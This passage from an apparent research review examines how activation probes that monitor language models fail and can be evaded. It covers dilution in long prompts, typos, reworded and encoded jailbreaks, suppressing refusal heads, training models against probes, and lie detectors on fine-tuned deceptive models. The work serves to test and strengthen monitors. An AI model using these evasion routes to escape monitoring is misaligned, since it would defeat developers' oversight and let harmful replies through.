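L is 0 throughout the training set, so nothing in the data pushes w·v towards zero. Suppose w·u = 3, w·v = 0.8 and b = −1.5, and the monitor flags scores above 0. In the training set, real cases score 1.5 and harmless ones −1.5, so the monitor separates them perfectly. But a harmless conversation with L = 4 scores 1.7 and sets off a false alarm.

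The same can happen with topic, format or position. If the false claim always comes at the end of a short prompt in training, a probe that reads the last token always reads close to the claim, but a real user may paste a long email with the claim in its second paragraph. Unmatched training data cause a different problem. If the real cases are mostly longer than the harmless ones, training rewards the probe for using length, as it rewarded using question marks in the dataset that Smith and colleagues had to correct. Held-out examples from the same dataset reveal neither problem, because they have the same gaps and accidental correlations.

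### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues designed their study of probes for Gemini around this difficulty. Their cyberattack probes read the user's prompt, not the reply, in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is hard because legitimate security work looks similar to an attack. Asking how to carry out an SQL injection counts as an attack, but asking how the intruders in the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw doesn't. Security experts wrote or labelled the short examples of both kinds.

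No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and the sets also contain different kinds of prompts. The everyday harmless prompts in the training set came from one Google product, and those in the validation and test sets came from another. The validation set, which determined the threshold, used only everyday prompts unrelated to coding, while the test set used only coding ones. Conversations with several turns appeared in training and testing but not in validation. Long prompts appeared only in the test set.

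These long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues made them by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories on a related subject. They placed attacks at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Because the team reused short requests, 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks contained a request that was also in the training data. The team removed those and kept the other 436.

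The table gives error rates in percent for some of the designs. "Hard negatives" are harmless conversations about security.

| Design | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Linear probe, maximum of a running average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
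| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 heads | 0.0 | 82.1 | 9.5 | 20.9 | 9.8 |
| Maximum over windows (selected) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 13.5 | 19.7 |

All of these designs miss between 8.6% and 13.7% of short attacks. Someone who tested only short prompts would have had little reason to prefer the selected design over the attention probe, which misses 29 times as many long attacks.

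### Why averaging fails on long inputs

If a linear probe gives token j the score sⱼ, the average over a prompt of n tokens is

f = (1/n) Σ sⱼ

If m of the tokens belong to a harmful passage and score s₁ on average, and the others score s₀, this is

f = s₀ + (m/n)(s₁ − s₀)

Suppose a prompt contains a harmful passage of 100 tokens with s₁ = 4, and its other tokens score −2. If the prompt has 200 tokens in total, the average is 1, and a monitor with its threshold at 0 flags it. If the prompt has 900,000 tokens, the average is −1.999, almost the same as the −2 it would be without the harmful passage, and the monitor does not flag it.

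An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A small network first turns each activation into a shorter vector yⱼ, and the probe learns two more vectors, q to decide how much a token counts and v to score it:

f = Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ)

(The probes in the study add up several such terms, called heads, which are part of the probe and not of the language model.) This helps if q·y is higher on harmful tokens. Suppose it is higher by a. The harmful passage then gets this share of the total weight:

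share = m·eᵃ / (m·eᵃ + n − m)

With a = 3, the 100 harmful tokens get 95% of the weight in the 200-token prompt but only 0.2% in the long one. For them to get half the weight in the long prompt, a would have to be about 9.1. Training on short prompts doesn't require such a large gap, since a gap of 3 is already enough there.

Taking the maximum avoids dilution altogether. Kramár and colleagues call this design MultiMax:

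f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Each head contributes only the score of its highest-scoring token, regardless of the prompt's length. A long harmless prompt is therefore more likely to contain a token that scores high by accident. If one harmless token in a million does so, independently of the others, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, while one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. The version with 20 heads caught every long attack, but it was useless on long prompts because it also flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

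The selected design takes the maximum over short windows instead of single tokens. Within each window of ten tokens ending at position t, it computes an attention-weighted average

v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ, with j running from t − 9 to t

where vⱼ is the token's score and αⱼ its attention weight. It then takes the largest v̄ₜ. A harmful passage longer than ten tokens fills at least one window, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute it. But an accidental spike on one token now has to outweigh its nine neighbours. If the tokens had equal weights and independent errors, averaging ten of them would shrink the random variation by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the real benefit is smaller, but it was enough to bring false alarms on long prompts down to 1.2%.

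Training on long prompts also works, as the table shows, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to keep moving data in and out. The window design got nearly the same results without training on long prompts.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error, and the results of some maximum-based designs varied widely between starts. When they chose the start and threshold with a heavier penalty on false alarms, the 82% fell to 23%. They also picked the window design after comparing designs on the test data, so its 3% is probably slightly optimistic. Finally, a request inserted into unrelated code is an artificial long prompt. A real user may spread the relevant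 details across the whole input, so that no single window contains them all.

Fixing the problem with length didn't fix the others. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, in which the user starts innocently and becomes explicit over several turns, and jailbreaks remained a problem for every design. The running average in the second row of the table caught nearly all long and multi-turn attacks but flagged three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

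The window design isn't better in general, either. Kramár and colleagues also tried their designs on public datasets with Gemma 2 9B, where the training and test data came from the same source. On those datasets, the plain attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983 and the window design 0.979. If they had chosen a design by ordinary held-out accuracy, they might well have picked the plain attention probe, which misses 88% of attacks in long prompts.

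Anyone building a monitor on the ten heads that seemed to produce agreement with false claims would face the same choice. Each head produces an output at every token, and the circuit doesn't determine how to combine those outputs into one score.

### When the evidence is spread over the whole conversation

Taking the maximum over tokens works poorly for some behaviours. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical or financial advice. They compared six ways of combining tokens. Plain averages and two kinds of weighted average worked best. Reading only the last token worked consistently poorly, and maxima over tokens or windows also did worse on most datasets. McKenzie and colleagues think this is because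 judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. A request for malware, however, can sit in a single sentence of a long prompt, so the right way to combine tokens depends on the behaviour.

They also took unusual care with their training data, which GPT-4o wrote. When they simply asked for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on particular words. So they had GPT-4o first invent pairs of situations, then write a message for each in a specified tone, language, length and style, keeping the two messages as similar as possible. They then removed ambiguous examples and those a classifier could sort by vocabulary alone, which left about 8,000. Probes trained on one language, length, tone or style were about as accurate on the others.

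Even so, some words still misled the probe. It rated a situation high-stakes when a user had left through the "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, but low-stakes after McKenzie and colleagues deleted the word "emergency". Jokes and phrases like "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score in serious situations.

On six outside datasets, including medical records, mental health posts and conversations with tool use, the best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91. But with a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model that read the text caught 55%. The probes did worse than nearly all the language models on the mental health posts, for reasons McKenzie and colleagues couldn't identify, but better than most of them on a multilingual set of harmful requests.

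McKenzie and colleagues improved the existing probe substantially by training it further on a few labelled examples from the target setting, half of them high-stakes. In a post about the work, they report that 32 examples raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, better than Llama-3.3-70B reading the text without such training. The synthetic data remained useful, since probes trained only on the new examples did worse, even with 256 of them.

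This is encouraging, but the new examples came from the same datasets as the test examples. The gain shows how well a probe adapts to a known source of traffic, and is little evidence of how it would perform on a source that nobody has sampled. The test was also easier than deployment because McKenzie and colleagues had removed ambiguous conversations from it. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so any bias in its labels affects both. Collecting the new examples could also be difficult, since 256 balanced examples include 128 cases of the behaviour. If the behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000, finding that many by random sampling would take about 1.3 million conversations. A team could instead search the conversations that the current probe scores highest, but it would then find few of the cases the probe misses.

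### Ordinary typing errors

Even small changes to the input can make a monitor miss more malicious prompts. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested probes that separate malicious prompts from benign ones in Llama-3.1-8B, using 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. They made about three small edits per prompt, such as hitting a neighbouring key, capitalising the wrong letter or ending a question with a full stop. A linear probe on the last token of the user's message caught 97.4% of malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate before the edits, and 85.4% after them. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so someone checking it alone would have missed the drop in detection.

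According to a judge model that compared the replies, the language model understood requests the same way with and without errors in 94.6% of cases, including a harsher test with a typo in every second word. But a single typo rotates the activation at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average. The effect on later tokens falls below 15% of that rotation within about ten tokens. A probe that reads one token is therefore vulnerable to an error close to that token and fairly safe from one further back.

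The table shows how many percentage points of detection each design lost at a 1% false positive rate.

| What the probe reads | A few errors, mostly near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Average of all tokens, after a small network | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention-weighted average of all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
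| Maximum over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

A small neural network reading the last token lost 12.5 points, so it was no improvement on the linear probe. Reading more tokens helped, but a plain average over all of them failed when errors appeared throughout the input, presumably because it can't give the damaged tokens less weight.

David and colleagues also tried two ways to make the last-token probe less sensitive to typos. Training it on prompts with random errors reduced the loss from 12 points to 3.7. A simpler method reduced it to 0.6. They appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, read the probe at the end of that text, where the effect of a typo has mostly faded, and discarded the text before the model wrote its reply. The extra text added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request.

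In a harder test from the same study, David and colleagues held out each of the 29 datasets in turn, training the probes on the other 28 and testing them on the one left out. Across the seven datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts, average AUROCs fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, even without typos. At a 1% false positive rate, the last-token probe caught only 39% of malicious prompts. Adding the typos lowered that figure by only another 3.5 points on average, but on several datasets the probe already caught few malicious prompts without them.

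Overall accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy on individual datasets. The attention probe classified 81% of all held-out prompts correctly. It correctly classified 99.5% of the harmless prompts in one dataset of requests to call software functions, but only 2.8% of those in another, where it flagged nearly everything. The maximum-based probe had the best overall accuracy, at 82%, but caught only 6.6% of one set of injection attacks in tool results. The last-token probe, the worst overall, caught all of them. These figures use a fixed threshold, so some of the failures may have occurred because all the scores for a dataset shifted up or down together. A different threshold might fix those failures, but a team that has to set the threshold before seeing the new traffic would not know which one to choose.

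### New kinds of lie

Probes for deception face a wider gap between training data and real use, because researchers can easily make a model lie on request but have few examples of the lies they most want to catch. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) measured what happens when the source of the lying changes. They first had 31 open models answer trivia questions under system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying, keeping only questions the model got right under a neutral prompt. They then fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide something, producing 13 test models. One assumes its user is a woman and chooses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

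The reported scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, where 0.5 is chance. On prompted lies, two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the fine-tuned models, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The best of the three was a probe that reads activations at a follow-up question about whether the model lied. Its training data included that question.

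Better results on stronger models wouldn't have predicted this. All the detectors tended to do better on prompted lies the more capable the model was. That trend could easily make someone too optimistic about using them on frontier models, because it comes entirely from the easier kind of lying.

A language model that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82 on the fine-tuned models, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to verify that these models knew the truth. They needed a check of this kind because a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might come to believe it or repeat it by reflex, and a lie detector would then be right not to flag the statement. They also examined seven existing families of models trained for such tests and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Poor results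 in earlier studies may therefore be partly due to statements wrongly labelled as lies.

That applies to some of the data used by Moustafa and colleagues, whose probes had an AUROC of around 0.14 when a model falsely denied having dangerous knowledge. Random label errors can't be the whole explanation, though, because they would pull the AUROC towards 0.5, not far below it. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the direction marking an invented fact is reversed for this kind of denial.

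Training on several kinds of lie may not solve this. Moustafa and colleagues tried fabrications, omissions, exaggerations and a mixture of all three, and the mixture was not the best choice on any of the four test sets. They used only 1,000 training examples each time, so the mixture had fewer of each kind, and a larger one might do better. The best layer to read also changed with the kind of lie. Moving a linear probe from a fifth of the way through the model to two thirds raised its AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 when the model was playing a game of persuasion, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on multiple-choice questions in a harmful context.

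Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, likewise found that access to more layers doesn't always help with kinds of lie absent from training, although larger probes did keep helping. Moustafa and colleagues saw only occasional gains from more flexible probes, so it would be unwise to count on larger probes to help.

Published scores for deception probes also need checking before anyone relies on them. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a linear probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it.

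### A test plan

None of these studies built a probe from a circuit, so a team that has such a probe should run both it and the whole-layer probe on every test below. These are possible tests for the monitor that detects agreement with false claims.

| What changes | How to build the test |
|---|---|
| Length and position | Put the same exchange into conversations of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, near the start, in the middle and at the end |
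| Number of turns | Have the user state the claim early and the model accept it several turns later |
| Topic | Leave all medical questions out of training, then all legal ones, and so on |
| Source | Leave out one dataset or product at a time |
| Surface form | Add typing errors near the end and throughout, and use other languages, code and tables |
| Kind of agreement | Train on explicit agreement and test on replies that silently build on the false claim |
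| Cause of the behaviour | Train on models told to flatter the user and test on models that do so because of their training |

Each change should apply to both harmful and harmless cases. If only the harmless cases are long, a probe can pass the length test by treating long inputs as harmless. Kramár and colleagues avoided this by building long versions of both attacks and ordinary requests. All versions of one exchange should go on the same side of the split between training and test data, as should paraphrases of one scenario.

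Hard negatives should resemble the behaviour in everything except what makes it harmful. For this monitor, they would include conversations in which the user is wrong and gets corrected, is right and gets agreement, or wants agreement on a matter of taste. They would also include questions about pasted documents, which depend on the same ten heads. The team can find more by running the monitor on ordinary traffic, having people label the highest-scoring conversations, and adding the harmless ones. Some of these can go into the training set, but others, from different users and topics, should stay in the test set to check whether the probe has done more than memorise its old mistakes.

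The team should set the threshold on the validation data and not change it afterwards. For each row of the table, it should report the false positive and false negative rates at that threshold, the number of cases used to calculate them, and the AUROC. If the error rates rise but the AUROC stays about the same, the scores have probably shifted as a whole, and a separate threshold for that kind of traffic may help if the system can recognise it. If the AUROC also falls sharply, a new threshold won't help.

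A miss rate averaged over all test cases mostly reflects how many cases of each kind were collected. A monitor that misses 2% of 900 short cases and 99% of 100 long ones has an average miss rate of 11.7%, which describes neither group. The same monitor would average 3.1% if the test set had 10 long cases instead of 100.

Each row needs enough cases to estimate its error rate. The Gemini study's error rates on harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so it probably tested 61 such conversations. The selected probe's 11.5% would then mean seven false alarms, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 22%. To show with the same confidence that an error rate is below 1%, a team needs about 300 cases with no errors. The cases have to be different from each other, because 300 long prompts built around the same 20 exchanges provide much less evidence than 300 different exchanges.

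Once a team has used a test set to choose the monitor's layer, design or threshold, it can no longer use that set to measure performance on unfamiliar input. The team should therefore hold out at least one source of traffic and one kind of agreement until all these choices are final.

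## Testing the monitor against attempts to avoid it

The sixth premise is that the monitor keeps working under pressure to avoid it. The unfamiliar inputs in the previous section don't test this, because nobody chose them to fool the monitor. The pressure can come from users who reword or encode their requests, from training that rewards a model for going unflagged, and from people who can change the model's weights. Which of these matter depends on the deployment.

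| Deployment | Users' inputs | Training | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own model, open to the public | Yes | If the monitor's score affects training | If the weights leak, or customers can fine-tune the model |
| An open-weight model that a company hosts | Yes, and attackers can experiment on their own copy | If the model's developer trained against a similar monitor | If the company hosts customers' fine-tunes |
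| Agents that a company runs internally | Mainly through outside material the agents read | If the monitor's score affects training | If insiders can alter the model |

Someone who runs a modified copy on their own hardware can leave the monitor out, so no monitor helps there. Training pressure can also arise indirectly when a team always releases the checkpoint with the fewest alarms. This selects for models that avoid the monitor, even if the monitor's score never enters the training objective.

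Few users will try to hide a model's flattery from the monitor for agreement with false claims. But the developer may well penalise the model for high scores on the monitor, and the model might then learn to flatter without activating the ten heads. Hostile users are the more obvious problem for a monitor of cyberattack requests.

### Whether hiding the signal removes the behaviour

A circuit-based monitor might withstand attempts to avoid it because the model needs the circuit to produce the harmful behaviour. Let s be the strength of the circuit's signal. Suppose the harmful behaviour occurs only when s > c, and the monitor raises an alarm when s > t, where t is no higher than c. Any attack that avoids the alarm must keep s ≤ t ≤ c, so the behaviour doesn't occur. If these conditions held for a real monitor, it would cover attacks nobody has thought of yet, which no test set can do.

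A monitor built on a circuit can withstand attempts to avoid it only if the behaviour cannot occur without the circuit, even on inputs chosen to find another route. Suppose the behaviour occurs when s + r > 3, where s is the circuit's contribution and r is that of other components. If r is 0.5 on every prompt the researchers tried, ablation will show that the circuit is necessary on those prompts, and a monitor that flags s above 2 will look safe. But an unusual prompt with r = 3.5 can produce the behaviour while s is 0, and the monitor will miss it.

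The monitor also has to read the same quantity the model uses. Suppose later layers respond to u·x, where x is the activation and u = (1, 0), but the monitor has learned the direction w = (0.8, 0.6) and scores w·x. For a plain harmful request with x = (3, 0), the model's signal is 3 and the monitor's score is 2.4. If rewording the request changes the activation to (3, −4), the model's signal is still 3 but the monitor's score falls to 0.

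The evidence for necessity is mixed at best. Pandey's ablations no longer showed it in Llama models with 70 billion parameters, and intervening on Frank's gate head alone barely changed how often Phi-4-mini refused. Intervening on ten heads reduced refusals further, but the model still refused about a quarter of the time, which suggests that it had other ways to produce refusals.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) provides the best evidence for the third condition. The researchers trained models that complied with harmful requests, using a fixed probe for harmfulness as the only safety signal. The probe soon stopped detecting harmfulness, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and newly trained probes could still detect it in the activations. Training had therefore moved the information away from the direction that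 the first probe read, which was possible because the harmful behaviour didn't depend on that exact direction.

This is stronger evidence against ordinary probes than against circuits. The researchers didn't train against a monitor that reads a circuit shown to be necessary, so the strongest form of the argument is untested.

The argument doesn't apply to some safety circuits. Frank's circuit, for example, produces refusal rather than harm. If an input keeps the gate from responding, the model is less likely to refuse a harmful request, and a monitor on the gate won't flag the request either. Such a monitor would tend to fail in the same cases as the refusals it was supposed to back up.

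### A compact circuit as a single point of failure

The opposing argument is that a small, known circuit is easy to attack, because an attacker has only a few components to suppress and can look them up if the researchers have published the circuit.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, examined 416 attention heads in the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared each head's activity on harmless requests, on harmful requests that the model refused, and on versions of those harmful requests that got past the refusal. Twenty-one heads contributed less to refusal on the successful attacks. Suppressing eight of these heads on ordinary harmful requests raised the model's rate of harmful compliance from about 0% to 95%. Suppressing all 21 raised it to 99.5%, while suppressing 21 random heads raised it to only 4%.

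Those eight heads would be a poor choice for a monitor. A circuit search would probably rank them highly because they have such a large effect on refusal, but their activity drops when an attack succeeds. Another 17 heads, mostly in layers 5 to 12, responded more strongly to the attacks than to plain harmful requests, and 80 responded similarly to both. A monitor should read heads like these. To identify them, the researcher has to record the heads' activity during successful attacks as well as run ablations.

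Frank's experiments with encoded requests show a related failure. Encoding weakened the detection signal by 66% in Qwen3-8B, 70% in Gemma-2-2B and 88% in Phi-4-mini, with 120 prompts tested in each model. In Qwen3-8B, encoding lowered the average score of the requests from 142.3 to 48.5, well below the harmless prompts' average of 110.5, so no choice of threshold could fix the failure.

Encoding the prompts also reduced the gate's influence. The measure of its necessity fell by 70% in Qwen3-8B and almost to zero in the other two models. When Frank restored the gate's normal activation in Phi-4-mini, an automated count of refusals rose from 0 to 58 in 120 replies. This suggests that the failure in that model was largely at the gate, though nobody checked the count by hand. The same test in Qwen3-8B produced no refusals, but that model had refused only 9 of the 120 unencoded prompts.

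In Phi-4-mini, the signal rose above the harmless level again in later layers, too late for the gate to use it. A monitor that also reads those layers might catch some of what the gate misses. Frank recommends testing deeper or redundant detectors but hasn't shown that they work. The later signal may reflect the input's form rather than its meaning, so a test would need harmless encoded prompts too. Otherwise, a monitor could get a perfect score by flagging every encoded prompt.

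### Reading more than the circuit

Yin and colleagues built a detector that reads many components instead of a few. It keeps the components whose activity differs clearly between harmless and harmful requests, puts their scores on a common scale, and combines the highest ones. It needs no training and only one run of the model.

The macro-F1 score averages performance on harmful and harmless inputs and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier. On this score, the detector averaged 0.89 across ten datasets on Llama-3-8B. The model's own refusals scored 0.80 as a detector, and WildGuard, the best of four dedicated safety classifiers, scored 0.88. The improvement over refusals was much larger on Gemma-2B, from 0.47 to 0.85. However, the detector reached only 0.75 on Llama-2-7B, so breadth doesn't guarantee good results.

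The attacks in these datasets were designed to bypass models' refusals, not to lower this detector's score. They show that information about harm can remain when a refusal fails, but someone who knew about the detector might still evade it. The analysis of individual heads in Llama-3-8B also relies on just 176 successful attacks from about 10,000 attempts.

Redundant routes to a behaviour undermine the claim that hiding the signal removes it, but they also give a broad monitor more to read. A linear probe on a whole layer isn't necessarily broad, because it reads only one direction, which can be as small a target as a circuit. Kramár and colleagues mention that Constitutional Classifiers++, a defence from Anthropic, applies probes to activations from every layer.

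### Reworded requests to Gemini

Users' inputs alone have defeated some probes. Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack monitors on known public jailbreaks and on 431 attacks that another language model had reworded. The reworded set is harder because the team optimised the rewording to evade monitoring. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Monitor | Public jailbreaks missed | Reworded attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
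|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe (maximum over windows) | 2.4 | 42.5 | 11.5 |
| Same design, maximum over single tokens | 3.6 | 23.0 | 11.5 |
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 70.5 | 47.6 | 8.2 |
| Attention-trained probe, maximum over single tokens | 0.8 | 3.9 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.7 | 20.7 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the prompt | 10.6 | 33.9 | 13.1 |

The selected probe did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on public jailbreaks but missed twice as many reworded attacks. With 431 attacks, the 95% confidence intervals for the miss rates are roughly 38% to 47% for the probe and 17% to 25% for Flash, so sampling error does not explain the difference. A team that tested only public jailbreaks would have wrongly concluded that the probe was more robust.

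All but one of the methods in the study missed more than 1% of the public jailbreaks. The exception missed 0.8%, but it also flagged 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security and 44% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker takes the defence into account.

Adding a second monitor helps only if the attack reaches it. In a cascade, an attack with a clearly low probe score is never passed to the language model behind the probe. A team can reduce this problem by also sending a random sample of low-scoring traffic to the language model. Suppose the team samples 1% of that traffic and the language model misses 21% of the attacks it checks. A user who sends 500 attacks that all fool the probe has about a 98% chance of being caught at least once, if the language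 model's misses are independent. Sampling is useful for finding persistent abuse, but it is unlikely to stop any particular harmful reply.

### Keeping part of the monitor secret

Another defence trains a secret signal into the model instead of looking for one that the model already uses. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) use a secret key to choose a random direction w in activation space for each of several layers. They then fine-tune the model so that its activations point towards w during harmful replies and away from it during harmless ones. The monitor measures the cosine between the activations and w, averaged over the reply with more weight on later tokens.

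The attacker in the tests knows the whole method except the key, and can't see the monitor's decisions. They can build a copy with a different key and look for requests that get past it. But two random directions in a space with 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so requests that get past the copy may not get past the original. An ordinary probe lacks this protection because anyone who trains a similar probe on the same model will find roughly the same direction. A circuit that others can find by repeating the search lacks it too.

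The table shows the percentage of harmful replies each monitor missed at a 1% false positive rate. Both columns use the same type of attack, but in the second the attacker also optimised against a stand-in for the monitor.

| Monitor | Attacker ignores the monitor | Attacker optimises against a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard, which reads text | 90 | 85 |
| Qwen3Guard, which reads text | 88 | 79 |
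| Ordinary activation probe | 75 | 93 |
| Monitor with a secret key | 68 | 37 |

Aremu and colleagues emphasise the second column, where the keyed monitor misses less than half as many harmful replies as any other. But an attacker who knows the method can also ignore the monitor, and against the keyed monitor this works better than trying to evade it. If the rates in the two columns are comparable, each monitor should be judged by the higher of its two miss rates, which is 68% for the keyed monitor and 88% to 93% for the others. The key still helps, but a monitor that misses 68% of harmful replies to a known type of attack isn't robust.

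Optimising against several keys at once didn't clearly improve the attacks. Of 1,000 candidates, 16 got past four monitors with different keys, and six of those also got past a fifth, a miss rate of 38% (95% confidence interval 18% to 61%). If the real key leaks, the protection disappears. The fine-tuning also lowered scores on seven standard benchmarks by up to 2.2 percentage points.

Secrecy depends on what the monitor does when it raises an alarm. If it visibly blocks a reply, users learn something from every attempt. If it only records the alarm for later review, it reveals less but lets the harmful reply through. Making each decision partly random can't replace a key that stays the same across queries because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, someone who keeps trying will eventually get past the monitor by chance.

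### Training against the monitor

Training a model against a monitor has also defeated some probes, but the outcome depends on how the training uses the monitor's score and whether the probe changes along with the model.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also tested updating the probes after every change to the model, using the model's current activations on the same labelled examples. This time, harmful behaviour fell substantially while general ability stayed at 95% or more of its original level. In a separate experiment on honesty, Qwen3-14B's score on a test of lying under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

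Newly trained probes still worked on these models. Their AUROCs were 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. But the harmfulness test used replies from an existing dataset, so it shows only that the models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless replies when given them as input. A monitor has to detect harm in the replies that the model itself writes after training.

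The models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. More often, they treated the request as a harmless one, gave a useless answer or produced garbled text. A low harm score therefore didn't mean that they had learned to respond well.

The type of training may matter too. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained Gemma-3-1B to write fewer toxic replies. In one method, a probe or a text classifier chose the better and worse of several replies, and the model learned to prefer the better one. The table shows how well probes could detect toxicity after training. Before training, 23% of replies were toxic.

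| What judged the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Wehner and Fritz trained some probes beforehand and held them out of the model's training. Surprisingly, these held-out probes worked worse after training with the text classifier than after training with probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training encourages the model to preserve the features a probe reads if the probe's score determines which replies are better. When the training objective instead penalised the probe's score directly, the AUROC of the probes used for training was slightly lower, at 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.97 after ordinary fine-tuning. Unlike choosing between finished replies, a direct penalty lets training adjust the activations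 to lower the score.

Wehner and Fritz ran each condition only once and call their results noisy. Toxicity is also easy to detect from text, so a model has less opportunity to hide it than to hide deception. They mention work by Gupta and Jenner in which attention probes and probes that take the maximum over tokens withstood training pressure better than ordinary linear probes.

A developer who trains against a monitor should keep at least one other monitor out of the process entirely, including the choice of checkpoint. If the probe used in training stops flagging the behaviour while the held-out monitor and human reviewers still find it, the model has learned to avoid that probe. For example, the developer might train against a probe on the ten heads that seemed to produce agreement with false claims, and reserve a whole-layer probe and a text-based monitor for checking.

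### When someone changes the weights

Weight changes can remove a refusal mechanism without removing the information that a monitor needs. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* starts training from a Llama model that had already been edited to stop it refusing. A probe trained after the edit could still detect harmfulness in the model's activations, with an AUROC of 0.89. This doesn't show whether a probe trained before the edit would still have worked, which is what matters to a company that hosts customers' modified models.

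The study also tested whether such an edit could undo safety training. The edit raised the harmfulness score of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the models trained with continuously updated probes by only −0.03 to +0.07. One likely reason is that those models hardly ever refused explicitly, so there was little refusal to remove. The researchers acknowledge that their jailbreak tests weren't adapted to the probe-based training. A fair test of changed weights would also include further fine-tuning by someone who knows about the monitor and is trying to keep it from triggering.

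### What a fair test reports

A robustness figure means little unless readers know how much the attacker knew about the monitor and the model. The attacker might know nothing about the monitor, know its design and train a copy, see its decisions, or have the weights of both the monitor and the model. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a probe on a Llama model caught every attack in two groups that the researchers had designed with its weaknesses in mind, but only 65% of those they had selected for a low score on the probe itself. At each level of knowledge, the test should also include the attacks available to less informed attackers, since the results for the keyed monitor show that the most elaborate attack isn't always the most successful.

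The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has an independent 26% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 95%. But an average of 26% could also mean that 26% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case repeating them changes nothing. A report should therefore give the results for each request as well as the average. Kramár and colleagues ran 20 trials on each of 100 requests, and found that letting the attacker learn from feedback over up to ten turns did no better than repeating the first turn.

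Testers also have to check that a reworded request still produces a harmful reply. A rewording can get past a monitor because it has made the request harmless, and the monitor is then right not to flag it. Kramár and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the monitor missed it and the reply was still harmful. Another model judged whether the reply was at least as harmful as the one that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. Frank did not run an equivalent check for encoded requests. The models mostly responded by decoding the text or treating it as a puzzle, and the study measured refusals, not whether the replies would have helped anyone cause harm.

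Different ways of counting can make the same monitor look good or bad. Suppose a team rewords 1,000 harmful requests and 400 of them still get harmful replies. The monitor misses 120 of those 400 and doesn't flag 330 of the 600 that have become harmless.

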